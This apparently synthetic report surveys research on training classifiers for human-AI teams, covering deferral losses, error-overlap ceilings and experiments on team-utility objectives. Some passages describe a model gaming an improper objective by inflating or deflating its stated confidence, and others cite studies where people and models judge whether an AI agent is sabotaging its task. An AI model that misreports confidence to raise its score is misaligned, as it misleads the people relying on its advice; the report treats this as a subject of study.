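# Measured gains from training AI models for human-AI team performance

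## What does it mean to train a model for the team?

A human-AI team is a person and a machine-learning model that work on the same decisions, such as a radiologist and a program that reads chest X-rays, or a moderator and a filter that flags abusive posts. Developers usually train the model as if it were going to work alone, using examples with known answers and adjusting it until it gets as many right as possible. The result is an accuracy-trained model. If they instead adjust it until the person and model together get as many right as possible, the result is a team-trained model. The two models can differ because a model with a capable partner doesn't need to be good at everything. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) compares this to tennis, where the top-ranked singles player isn't necessarily the best doubles partner.

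Most of the research concerns classification, where each case has one right answer from a fixed list. Its recurring questions are how much better the team does when developers train the model for the team, and how reliable the measured improvement is.

### Deferral and advice

Researchers have mostly studied two ways of dividing the work. In the first, called deferral, software assigns each case to either the model or a human to decide. In content moderation, for example, the model often removes obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to a person. Researchers call that person the expert, regardless of skill.

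When a model gives advice, the human sees its recommendation and makes the final decision. Bansal and colleagues study a simple version, in which the user sees an answer with a confidence score and either accepts it or works the case out from scratch, which takes time and effort. They score the result by team utility, the value of the final decisions minus a penalty for human effort. The user decides when to rely on the model, and a developer can influence that choice only through what the model recommends and how confident it appears.

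Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, take the choice of who decides away from the human because of over-reliance. People who get a second opinion from a model tend to follow it even when it is wrong. But with deferral, only one party's knowledge goes into each decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which the right answer depends on two features, and the model is given one while the human is given the other. Neither can reliably get the answer alone, so even a perfect choice between them leaves errors. Merging the two answers with a statistical rule could do better there, and Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, count such merging as a separate, less common form of teamwork.

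### The deferral loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. In ordinary training, the loss is roughly the share of cases the model gets wrong. The deferral loss is the model's errors on the cases it handles itself plus the human's errors on the cases it hands over.

In symbols, let x be a case, y its right answer, m(x) the model's answer and h the human's answer. The deferral rule r(x) equals 0 when the model keeps the case and 1 when the case goes to the human. (Many papers call r the rejector.) With P for probability:

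- Accuracy training minimises P[m(x) ≠ y].
- Team training minimises P[r(x) = 0 and m(x) ≠ y] + P[r(x) = 1 and h ≠ y].

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses this form and allows for an extra penalty each time the human has to step in. The model's answer m(x) appears only in the first term, and only for cases with r(x) = 0, so a wrong answer on a case that goes to the human doesn't add to the loss. The second term contains the human's errors, which the developer can't remove by training; the developer can only change which cases the human gets.

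Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, P[r(x) = 0]. It matters because human time is limited, and a team that sends 60% of its cases to a doctor needs far more of that time than one that sends 5%.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that the ideal deferral rule for any fixed model compares the model's expected error with the human's on each case. The rule gives the human the cases where the model's expected error is higher, starting with the widest gaps if human time is limited. It is harder to learn this rule from data than to state it. A doctor may outperform even an excellent model because she has met the patient, and Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a deferral rule without access to what she knows will have trouble identifying the cases where that knowledge helps her.

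### A less accurate model in a better team

Suppose a hospital has ten scans to read, six clear and four faint, each with one of five possible diagnoses. The deferral rule can separate clear scans from faint ones, but can't predict who will be right on a particular scan. The numbers below are invented counts of correct diagnoses.

| | Six clear scans | Four faint scans | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
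| Expert alone | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Accuracy-trained model alone | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Team-trained model alone | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Expert with accuracy-trained model | 5 (expert) | 3 (model) | 8 |
| Expert with team-trained model | 5 (expert) | 4 (model) | 9 |

In both teams, the best rule is to send the clear scans to the expert and have the model read the faint ones, for a coverage of 40%. The team-trained model is worse by itself, with 6 scans right instead of 7, because it gets two fewer clear scans right and one more faint scan. But the expert reads the clear scans, so only the improvement on faint scans affects the team's result, and the team gets 9 right instead of 8.

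Adding the expert and a sensible deferral rule raises the accuracy-trained model's score from 7 to 8 without any team training. Team training accounts only for the one additional scan that brings the score to 9. Comparing the 9 with the 7 would therefore overstate the effect of team training, because part of the improvement came from routing scans to the expert.

The example assumes that the model can't learn both kinds of scan equally well. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case where this is true. Their classifier can only draw a straight boundary, and the data contain two groups that no single straight boundary can fit. Training the classifier for accuracy probably produces a compromise that fits neither group well. Since the expert is perfect on the larger group, the classifier should fit only the smaller one. If the classifier could represent any boundary, the classifier that is best on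 its own would also be best for the team.

### Joint training, staged training and the confidence rules

Joint training fits the model and the deferral rule together on one team objective, as in *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020).

1. Each training example contains the case, the right answer and an answer that a human gave earlier.
2. The deferral rule outputs a fraction q between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, because the training algorithm needs quantities that change smoothly.
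3. The loss scores a blend of the two answers, with weight q on the human's and 1 − q on the model's, plus a charge proportional to q for the human's time.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model and the rule together to lower that loss. Where q is close to 1, the model's answer barely affects the blend, so the adjustments to the model go mostly to cases it is likely to keep.
5. In use, the system converts q and the model's confidence back into a yes or no.

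Other researchers replace the deferral loss with different smooth stand-ins, which they call surrogate losses.

In staged training, the developer first trains the model for accuracy, then freezes it and fits only the deferral rule. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls this the two-stage scenario and notes that it is common in practice, where a trained model often already exists. Staged training can take full account of the human in choosing which cases to pass on, but it can't change what the model is good at.

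Two deferral rules for a frozen model come up again and again as baselines:

- **The confidence threshold** passes a case to the human when the model's confidence in its own top answer falls below a cutoff. It needs no information about the human. Papers also call it selective prediction.
- **The confidence comparison** needs a second model, which the developer trains on past human answers to estimate how likely the human is to be right on each case. The case goes to the human if that estimate exceeds the classifier's confidence in its own answer.

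*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a melanoma example in which the two rules lead to different decisions. Suppose a model is bad at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, and its confidence on them is suitably low. A confidence threshold sends them all to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should keep these cases despite its low confidence. A confidence comparison can detect this, provided the second model was trained on enough of the doctor's mistakes.

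### Where the idea came from

Before anyone trained models for teams, researchers worked on rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri were the first to train a predictor and a deferral function jointly, in 2016. Madras and colleagues then replaced the fixed penalty with the actual loss of whoever decides the case next, and named the result learning to defer. They showed that rejection learning is the special case in which that decision-maker has the same loss on every case. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues studied photographs of the eye that doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They predicted the doctors' error and the algorithm's error on each image and used the difference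 to divide the images between them, an early form of confidence comparison. They kept the diagnostic network fixed. A year later, Wilder and colleagues trained the predictive model jointly with the routing, using answers from real people.

### Simulated experts, recorded labels and live studies

Human-AI experiments often use a simulated human. Madras and colleagues found real decision data hard to obtain, so they trained a second classifier to act as the decision-maker and gave it information that the first one lacked. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend, the extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which partly reveals the outcome being predicted. This simulated expert had an error rate of 24%, against 29% for the baseline model. To imitate an inconsistent human, they flipped its decisions on younger defendants with 30% probability.

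A simulated expert is good for checking that a training method works as it should in theory, because the experimenter knows exactly where the expert is strong, can vary those strengths, and can see whether the model adapts. But the size of the gain depends on the expert that the experimenter chose to build. In one of their tests, Mozannar and colleagues use an expert who is perfect on some categories of image and guesses at random on the rest. This creates a very clear division of labour between model and expert, and there's no particular reason to expect one so clear with a real radiologist.

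Recorded labels are an improvement because they contain real human mistakes. People gave these answers earlier, without the system under test, and the experiment replays them as the expert's decisions. Wilder and colleagues use galaxy images, with one volunteer's label as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. They also use 127 images of lymph-node tissue that pathologists had read under time pressure. Over 68% of the human errors on the tissue images fell in a region holding just 10% of the cases. Recorded labels preserve such patterns, so they can show whether real human errors are ones a model can exploit.

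They can't show how people react to the system. Replaying a label assumes that the pathologist would have given the same answer if software had picked out that slide for them, perhaps as the twentieth hard slide in a row. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its own analysis leaves out changes in expert behaviour. The problem is greater when the system gives advice, because an answer someone gave alone doesn't show whether they would have accepted a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues assume a rational user who trusts the model's stated confidence and accepts its recommendation whenever that confidence is high enough.

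The only experiments that can detect such reactions are live studies, in which people work with the system or on the cases it sends them. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one user study in which improving the model made the team perform worse. In live studies, however, every extra model in the comparison needs more human work, and variation between people can easily hide a small difference between two models.

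### Three quantities that papers call the gain

Papers report at least three different quantities as the gain from human-AI teamwork, and a large value of one implies very little about the others.

*Team over human alone* compares how well people do with the model and without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this human augmentation. It pooled 106 experiments and found a gain of 0.64 on Hedges' g, a scale that measures differences in standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update restricted to generative AI, found a gain of 0.53 from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers.

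*Team over the better member.* This standard, which the same researchers call synergy, requires the team to beat whichever of the human and the AI does better alone. On average, teams don't meet it. The pooled effect was −0.23 in 2024 and is −0.35 in the update, which uses the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after input from the AI, so that average mainly reflects AI advice and provides little evidence about deferral.

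This report is about how much better a team performs when the same human works with a team-trained model instead of an accuracy-trained one. The two teams differ only in how the developer trained the model. Neither meta-analysis estimates this gain.

The eye-image study by Raghu and colleagues shows how much these gains can differ. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best division of images between them had an error rate of about 3.5%, partly because doctors used the time they saved to give extra opinions on the remaining images. The team therefore improved on the doctors by about 2 percentage points and on the algorithm by about half a point. The gain from team training is unknown because the study had only one diagnostic model, and nobody trained it for the team.

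In the ten-scan example, the team-trained team beats the expert alone by 3 scans and the accuracy-trained team by 1. Its margin over the better member depends on which model stands in for "AI alone". The margin is 2 scans against the accuracy-trained model, which gets 7 right, and 3 against the team's own model, which gets 6. The larger figure overstates the benefit, since team training made that model worse alone. The 1-scan difference between the teams depends on the accuracy-trained model's deferral rule. A poor rule, such as one that has the model keep all ten scans, would lower its team's score from 8 to 7 and double the apparent gain from team training without any change to the team-trained model.

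## How much can team training gain at most?

When a team chooses between the model's answer and the human's, its error rate cannot fall below the error overlap, the share of cases that both get wrong. The team would reach this limit with perfect routing, which means always choosing the right answer when either member has it.

If the model's error rate is a, the human's is b, and both are wrong on a share o of cases, the team can improve on its better member by at most min(a, b) − o, because the better member alone has an error rate of min(a, b).

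Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and a human on 15%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 15% = 1.5% of cases, and perfect routing gains 8.5 points over the model alone. If both are wrong on 8% of cases, the gain is only 2 points. If both are wrong on 10%, the human is wrong wherever the model is, and routing gains nothing.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, derive the same ceiling from two other shares. The "opportunity" is the share of cases where only the human is right (a − o), and the "risk" is the share where only the model is right (b − o). The ceiling is the smaller of the two, so a pair has little to gain if either share is small. On one set of factual questions, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 7.9% and a panel of people scored 80.4%. Perfect routing would have scored 81.7%, 1.3 points above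 the people. On 105 questions about whether an AI agent was sabotaging its task, the model scored 63.8% and the people 61.0%, and perfect routing would have added 20 points.

### Why a real rule falls short of the ceiling

A real deferral rule must assign each case using only its features x, before anyone knows who is right. Okati and colleagues proved that the best rule sends each case to whoever has the lower expected error given x. Any rule's error is therefore at least the average, over x, of the smaller of the two expected errors. That average can't be lower than the overlap, and it is often much higher.

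In the two invented examples below, a model is wrong on 10% of cases and a human on 15%. The examples differ in how these errors are divided between two groups of cases. In both, the features show only which group a case belongs to.

| | Model wrong | Human wrong | Best choice | Team wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposite strengths** | | | | |
| First half of cases | 4% | 20% | Model | 4% |
| Second half | 16% | 10% | Human | 10% |
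| All cases | 10% | 15% | | 7% |
| **Shared difficulty** | | | | |
| Easy cases (80%) | 2% | 5% | Model | 2% |
| Hard cases (20%) | 42% | 55% | Model | 42% |
| All cases | 10% | 15% | | 10% |

The following figures assume that errors are independent within each group. With opposite strengths, the overlap is 1.2%, so perfect routing would gain 8.8 points, while the best real rule gains 3. With shared difficulty, the overlap is 4.7%, so perfect routing would still gain 5.3 points, but the best real rule gains nothing. The human could correct many of the model's mistakes on the hard cases, but the features don't show which ones.

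Shi and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real data. They collected answers to 3,957 questions about AI oversight, such as whether a message is deceptive or a robot's task is unsafe. Panels of three online raters, deciding by vote, got 62.5% right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3%. Perfect routing would have scored 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Claude alone. Shi and colleagues then tested routing rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human-model pairing. They used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, which overstates how well the rules work, but the average result was still 0.3 points worse than the better single source.

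The confidence scores were too weak a guide for choosing between the AI's answer and the humans'. When one of Sonnet's right answers was paired with a wrong one, its stated confidence was higher on the right one about 73% of the time. For the human panels, agreement among raters was higher on the right answer 64% of the time. With Gemini 3 Flash, one fitted rule always kept the AI's answer and so missed all 418 corrections that the humans could have made. Nobody retrained Sonnet or Gemini in these tests, so the result is about how hard routing is.

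### Why an ideal model needs no team training

Mozannar and Sontag separate what routing can gain from what retraining can gain. Their argument applies to the plain error rate, where every mistake counts the same.

1. Take all the X-rays that look the same to the model. Say that 70% of these patients have pneumonia and 30% don't.
2. If the model keeps these cases, its best answer is the likelier one, pneumonia, which is wrong 30% of the time.
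3. If the human takes them, the model's answer has no effect on the team's error. Answering "pneumonia" does no harm.
4. So the likeliest answer is the best one for the team whichever way the rule decides. It is also the answer that makes the model most accurate alone.
5. The same holds for every other set of look-alike cases. The best model for the team is therefore the most accurate model, and only the deferral rule needs to take the human into account.

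A developer who reached this ideal would get the whole gain from routing and none from retraining. A fixed charge for the human's time would change only the rule for when to defer to the human.

Retraining can always reduce the overlap, but this doesn't contradict the ceiling, because a smaller overlap helps a deferral team only if the case's features give some clue to who is right. Suppose the radiologist also answers "pneumonia" on all of these X-rays. A model that always answered "no pneumonia" would bring the overlap to zero, because one of the two would be right every time. But the rule would have no way to identify which one, and each case it left with the model would have a 70% chance of error.

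### What leaves room for retraining

Real models fall short of the ideal because they have limited capacity, they learn from limited data, or the training algorithm fails to find the best solution. Retraining a model for the team can help only if the model has at least one of these limitations.

The possible gain from team training is clearest when the model has limited capacity. For example, four kinds of case might sit at the corners of a square, with right answers that alternate between yes and no around it. A model that can only draw a straight line gets at most three corners right, and training determines which one it gets wrong. If one corner is slightly rarer than the others, accuracy training gives up that one. If the expert is right only on a different corner, neither the model nor the expert gets the rare corner right, and the team errs on almost 25% of cases. Joint training would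 instead give up the expert's corner and defer those cases to the expert, so the team would make no errors.

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) prove limits on the gap in team error between staged and joint training for problems with two possible answers. The limits depend on the VC dimension of the available models, d(H), and that of the available deferral rules, d(R). The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points to which it can assign every combination of the two answers. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. If the classes of models and rules are the most favourable ones with these dimensions, and the data and expert are then the worst possible for staged training, the gap lies between 1/(d(H) + 1) and d(R)/d(H).

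For straight lines the lower limit is 1/4, which the square example approaches. For models with a VC dimension of 1,000 and rules with a VC dimension of 10, the worst-case gap is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. So the potential benefit of joint training shrinks as the model becomes richer relative to the rule. But we can infer little about a typical dataset from these worst cases. The upper limit is also uninformative when the rule is as complex as the model, since it then allows a gap of 100%. That situation is common. Mozannar and Sontag's method, for example, builds the rule by adding one more output to the classifier's network. Charusaie and colleagues also test the role of capacity in experiments with more than two possible answers.

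Limited data can favour either kind of training. If there are too few examples to learn the whole task, a team-trained model can concentrate on the cases where the human is weak, and Mozannar and Sontag expect larger gains there. Often, though, the human's answers are what's scarce. A hospital might have 100,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, of which its new radiologist has read 500. Basic joint training can use only those 500, while staged training can fit the model on the full set and use the 500 just for the rule. Charusaie and colleagues show that staged training then has a tighter guarantee on its error, provided the best possible classifier is within the model's reach. The guarantee is only an upper limit, so staged training may not do better in practice. But joint training has no advantage in that situation, and may do worse because it discards data.

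Joint training is also harder to optimise than staged training, which consists of two ordinary classification problems that existing tools handle well. A joint training run that ends in a poor solution can lose the advantage that joint training has in theory.

### Information that only the human has

With an ideal model, deferring to a human helps only if the human has information the model lacks. For example, a person who sees only the same X-ray as the model can't be more accurate on average than a model that always gives the most likely diagnosis. If pneumonia is 70% likely given everything in the image, answering "pneumonia" is right 70% of the time, and no other way of answering from the image does better.

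A radiologist who has also read the patient's medical records can do better. If she is right on 90% of these look-alike cases, deferring them to her raises accuracy on that group by 20 points, and no amount of training on X-rays alone would let the model match her. Her extra information makes routing more valuable, but retraining the model still wouldn't help. Charusaie and colleagues add the same caution to their theorem. With a very rich class of models, it may be unnecessary to know the human's track record when training the classifier, but deferral may still be necessary for the lowest error.

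### How much do people and models overlap?

The usual measure comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*. They count how often two parties are both right or both wrong, then subtract the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. The result, called error consistency or κ, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Error consistency (κ) is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both parties fail on exactly the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image-recognition networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. A standard network, ResNet-50, had an average κ of 0.068 with the human observers, barely above chance. Pairs of humans averaged 0.331. The κ between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system was 0.711.

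Current models can be far closer to people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on black silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Four commercial models matched or exceeded it, with the highest values between 0.54 and 0.59. But of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 had a κ below the human average, at a median of 78% of it.

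Given the two error rates, κ determines the overlap, which is the share of cases that both the human and the model get wrong. If the model is wrong on 10% of cases and the human on 15%, chance agreement is 78% and the overlap is 1.5% plus 11% times κ.

| Source of the κ value | κ | Overlap | Most that perfect routing can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.5% | 8.5 points |
| ResNet-50 and a person, conflicting images | 0.068 | 2.2% | 7.8 points |
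| Two people, conflicting images | 0.331 | 5.1% | 4.9 points |
| Most human-like models and people, silhouettes | 0.54–0.59 | 7.4–8.0% | 2.0–2.6 points |

The conversion only gives a sense of scale, because people and models made many more errors in the experiments. The table also doesn't show a trend over time, because silhouettes already produced more human-like errors than the other altered images in 2020. Athreya and Malladi used just 80 silhouettes. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend at least 1,000 trials, because even with 400 the confidence interval on κ can be about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed older benchmarks, the gap between humans and machines held up, but many differences between models did not.

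A more robust finding is that a person and a model usually overlap less than two models do. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five networks classified 4,800 distorted images. The estimated correlation in underlying confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations aren't on the same scale as κ. But combining a person with a network beat both two people and two networks only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. Shi and colleagues found the same ordering with current language models. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between humans and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

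Even an error correlation of 0.41 lowers the maximum gain considerably. Humans and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. That extra overlap reduced the maximum gain from 21.7 points to 12.7.

In other tasks, the overlap between human and model errors varies widely. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of fine-tuned language models with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The model pair and the expert majority were both wrong on 22.5% of the pitches, close to the 21.7% expected if their errors were independent. Always choosing the correct answer when either side had it would have raised accuracy from the models' 62.9% to 77.5%. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human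 and model errors are positively correlated, and strongly so on the benchmark ForecastBench. Changing the prompts didn't reliably remove the correlation.

One reason for the overlap is that some cases are hard for everyone. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point to screening mammograms, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. They also cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same tests far more often than chance predicted.

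Overlap between human and model errors is hard to measure when errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues imagine a clinician who is wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model that is wrong on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. Even then, a hospital that checked 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing that the real overlap is below 1.2 times that figure. With 20,000 cases, the chance would be 60%.

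These figures all describe people who answered alone, and advice can increase the overlap between their errors and the model's. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the raters correctly answered 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. They didn't establish that raters were randomly assigned, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups.

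### What happens as models become more accurate

The possible gain is largest when the human and the model are equally accurate. If the human is wrong on 15% of cases and their errors are independent, perfect routing gains 10.5 points with a model that is wrong on 30% of cases and 12.75 points with one that is wrong on 15%. As the model improves further, the gain shrinks to 8.5 points at a 10% error rate and 1.7 points at 2%.

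The ceiling falls faster if people also make the model's remaining errors. A new version of a model might be wrong on 8% of cases instead of 10%, while the share of cases that both it and the human get wrong rises from 1.5% to 6%. The model has improved by 2 points, but the ceiling has fallen from 8.5 points to 2, and a perfectly routed team would make four times as many errors as before. Amoei and colleagues warn hospitals to watch for this after updates.

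*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that κ with humans necessarily approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. There are too few errors left to coincide. A low κ therefore doesn't show that a very accurate model still has much to gain from a human partner. It is safer to compare the overlap in errors with the model's error rate.

Shi and colleagues' 12.7-point ceiling also depends on their choice of tasks. They kept only tests on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected tests most often because models already scored too high. On two rejected tests the model scored about 96%, so a human partner could have added at most about 4 points. Those points may still matter where a single mistake could do serious harm.

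Higher accuracy also leaves less to gain from retraining, since a model near the ideal is already close to the best model for the team. But a human still has the advantage of any information the model lacks. Even if a model reads X-rays perfectly, the radiologist has the patient's records to add, until someone gives those records to the model.

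## Does a team-utility loss raise the utility a team receives?

A developer can include team utility in the training loss of a model that gives advice. Bansal and colleagues tested this by retraining accuracy-trained models to raise the team's expected utility, which depends partly on the model's confidence. Expected utility mostly rose, but the team's empirical utility, which counts right and wrong final decisions, fell on all four of their real datasets.

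### The payoffs and the acceptance threshold

A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points, whether the user accepts the model's answer or solves the case alone. Solving it alone also subtracts λ points for the user's effort.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's answer | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Bansal and colleagues simulated their rational, trusting user, who has the same probability a of solving any case correctly. If the model's stated confidence is p, the user compares two expected payoffs:

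- Accepting is worth p − β(1 − p).
- Solving is worth a − β(1 − a) − λ.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β). The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. The main experiments use a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the threshold is 0.75. With these values, solving always earns 0.5, and accepting an answer that has a 75% chance of being right earns an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

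The main experiments assume a human with a = 1, who never makes a mistake, so the model has no human errors to correct. It can only save effort, by being reliable enough on some cases that the human can skip them. So these experiments can't show whether a model could learn to do well on the cases a person tends to get wrong.

It is also doubtful that real people would follow the threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two user studies in which more accurate confidence scores didn't lead to better decisions. In one, by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people tended to do better when the scores were skewed towards over- or underconfidence. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, showing confidence scores helped, but their accuracy made no difference.

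### Why training started from the accuracy-trained model

When the model's confidence is below the threshold, the human solves the case and the team earns the same amount whatever the model's answer was. The loss is therefore flat there, so gradient descent, the usual training method, has no slope to follow. Models with random starting values were uncertain about every case, so their loss never changed. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the model already trained for accuracy, which was confident about some cases.

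The researchers used two synthetic datasets and four real ones: German credit records, loan applications from the credit-scoring company FICO, criminal defendants' records for predicting reoffending, and hospital records from the MIMIC database. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each dataset and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

### Expected utility rose and empirical utility fell

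On MIMIC, retraining the linear model raised expected utility by 0.066 but lowered empirical utility by 0.035. On FICO, the linear model's expected utility also rose, but empirical utility fell by 0.075. Empirical utility also fell on the other two real datasets, and with both types of model. Exceptions to the rise in expected utility included the neural network on the German credit data.

Empirical utility and expected utility are both computed with the same simulated human, not with real participants, and differ only in how they score an answer that the human accepts. With β = 1, empirical utility gives 1 point if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Expected utility replaces the actual outcome with the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the model was 80% confident and right, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it was 80% confident and wrong, it gave the right answer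 a probability of only 20%, so the score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

Suppose the model's confidence is accurate, so that it is right on 80% of the cases where it claims 80%. Accepting those answers earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in empirical utility, which beats the 0.5 from solving. In expected utility it earns only 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is worse than solving. The same calculation at other levels of confidence gives:

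| Model's confidence (accurate) | Accepting, empirical utility | Accepting, expected utility | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Expected utility penalizes an accurate model's advice twice for uncertainty, once because the advice is sometimes wrong and again because the model was less than certain when it was right. The human benefits from accepting advice when the model's confidence is above 75%, but expected utility favors accepting it only above about 85%. A model trained on expected utility can therefore improve its score by becoming less confident about cases between these two thresholds. The human then solves those cases, and the team loses useful advice.

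The model can also raise its score by overstating its confidence. If it assigns 99% to the cases where it is right 80% of the time, its expected utility on those cases rises from 0.36 to 0.59. The human accepts the same answers as before, so empirical utility stays at 0.6. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that scoring a forecaster by the probability they gave to the actual outcome is improper, meaning that honest probabilities don't always earn the best score. Log-loss, the standard loss for accuracy training, uses the logarithm of that probability, which makes it a proper scoring rule.

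Bansal and colleagues cite *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019), which describes the general problem of a training loss that poorly approximates the measure people care about. The paper proposes adjusting the loss throughout training, based on the model's held-out score on that measure.

### How retraining removed the benefit on FICO

On the FICO dataset, retraining the model for team utility eliminated the benefit of its advice. A human who solves every loan application earns a utility of 0.5 per case. With advice from the accuracy-trained linear model, the team's empirical utility was 0.575, a gain of 0.075 per case. After retraining, expected and empirical utility were both exactly 0.5.

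The two measures agreed because the retrained model became uncertain about every application. The human therefore accepted none of its recommendations and decided every application alone, so the team received the same utility as the human would have without a model. Retraining raised expected utility, since the accuracy-trained model had scored below 0.5 on that measure, but it also removed all the benefit of the model's advice. The linear model for predicting reoffending also became uncertain about every case.

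Such a collapse is hard to undo with further training because once every case is below the threshold, the loss is flat everywhere, as it was for the models with random starting values.

### Was the training algorithm at fault?

Disappointing results could also come from an optimiser that fails to find the best model. *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, an earlier draft, suggested this as one explanation for small gains, the other being that the datasets left nothing to gain. The draft's loss used the logarithm of utility, and the draft reported a single utility figure, averaged over 150 runs. On the real datasets that figure changed very little, from no change for two of the linear models to a gain of 0.018 for the neural network on FICO. Where utility didn't improve, the retrained model made the same predictions as the accuracy-trained one, which suggests that training had got stuck at its starting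 point.

For the published paper, Bansal and colleagues ran an exhaustive search, which ruled out poor optimisation as the sole cause. The FICO results also suggest that the quantity being optimised is part of the problem. In the draft, the linear FICO model did not change and the team lost nothing. In the published version, the model reached a higher expected utility, but the team lost 0.075.

The draft's results on synthetic data show that training for team utility can work when a simple model can't fit every case. On a dataset built to illustrate the argument, the retrained linear model's accuracy fell from 86% to about 70%, but utility rose by 0.165. The model became less accurate on cases the human would solve anyway, but was correct with high confidence on more of the others. With the neural network, which already got 98% of that dataset right, utility rose by only 0.008. This fits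 the earlier argument that retraining can help more when the model's capacity is limited.

The best AI partner may be hard to find even with the right objective. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study a human who decides whether to hand a case to an AI system without reviewing its choice, when each sees only some of the features. They prove that the best AI system for this team can outperform the most accurate one by an arbitrarily large margin, but that finding it is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every problem.

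One shortcut is to see where people use the system, retrain it for those cases, and repeat. For example, a flight-booking assistant that nobody uses for business trips could be retrained on personal trips alone. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process settles on a system that is only locally optimal, so a very different design might be better, but in their simulations it often did quite well. Bansal and colleagues considered a similar approach in their draft, giving more weight to cases where the human would rely on the model, but early analysis suggested that the model could keep swinging back and forth.

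### The effects of human accuracy and error cost

The collapse on FICO, where the retrained model became uncertain about everything, depended on assuming a perfect human. When Bansal and colleagues lowered the human's accuracy to 80%, the retrained linear models for FICO and reoffending did not collapse, and they improved on the cases where the human would accept their answers.

The payoffs explain the change. With a = 0.8, solving a case yields a utility of only 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the acceptance threshold falls to 0.55. In expected utility, accepting advice from a model with accurate confidence is now worthwhile from about 66% confidence, down from 85%. Making the model less certain is much less useful when the human who takes over is slow and sometimes wrong.

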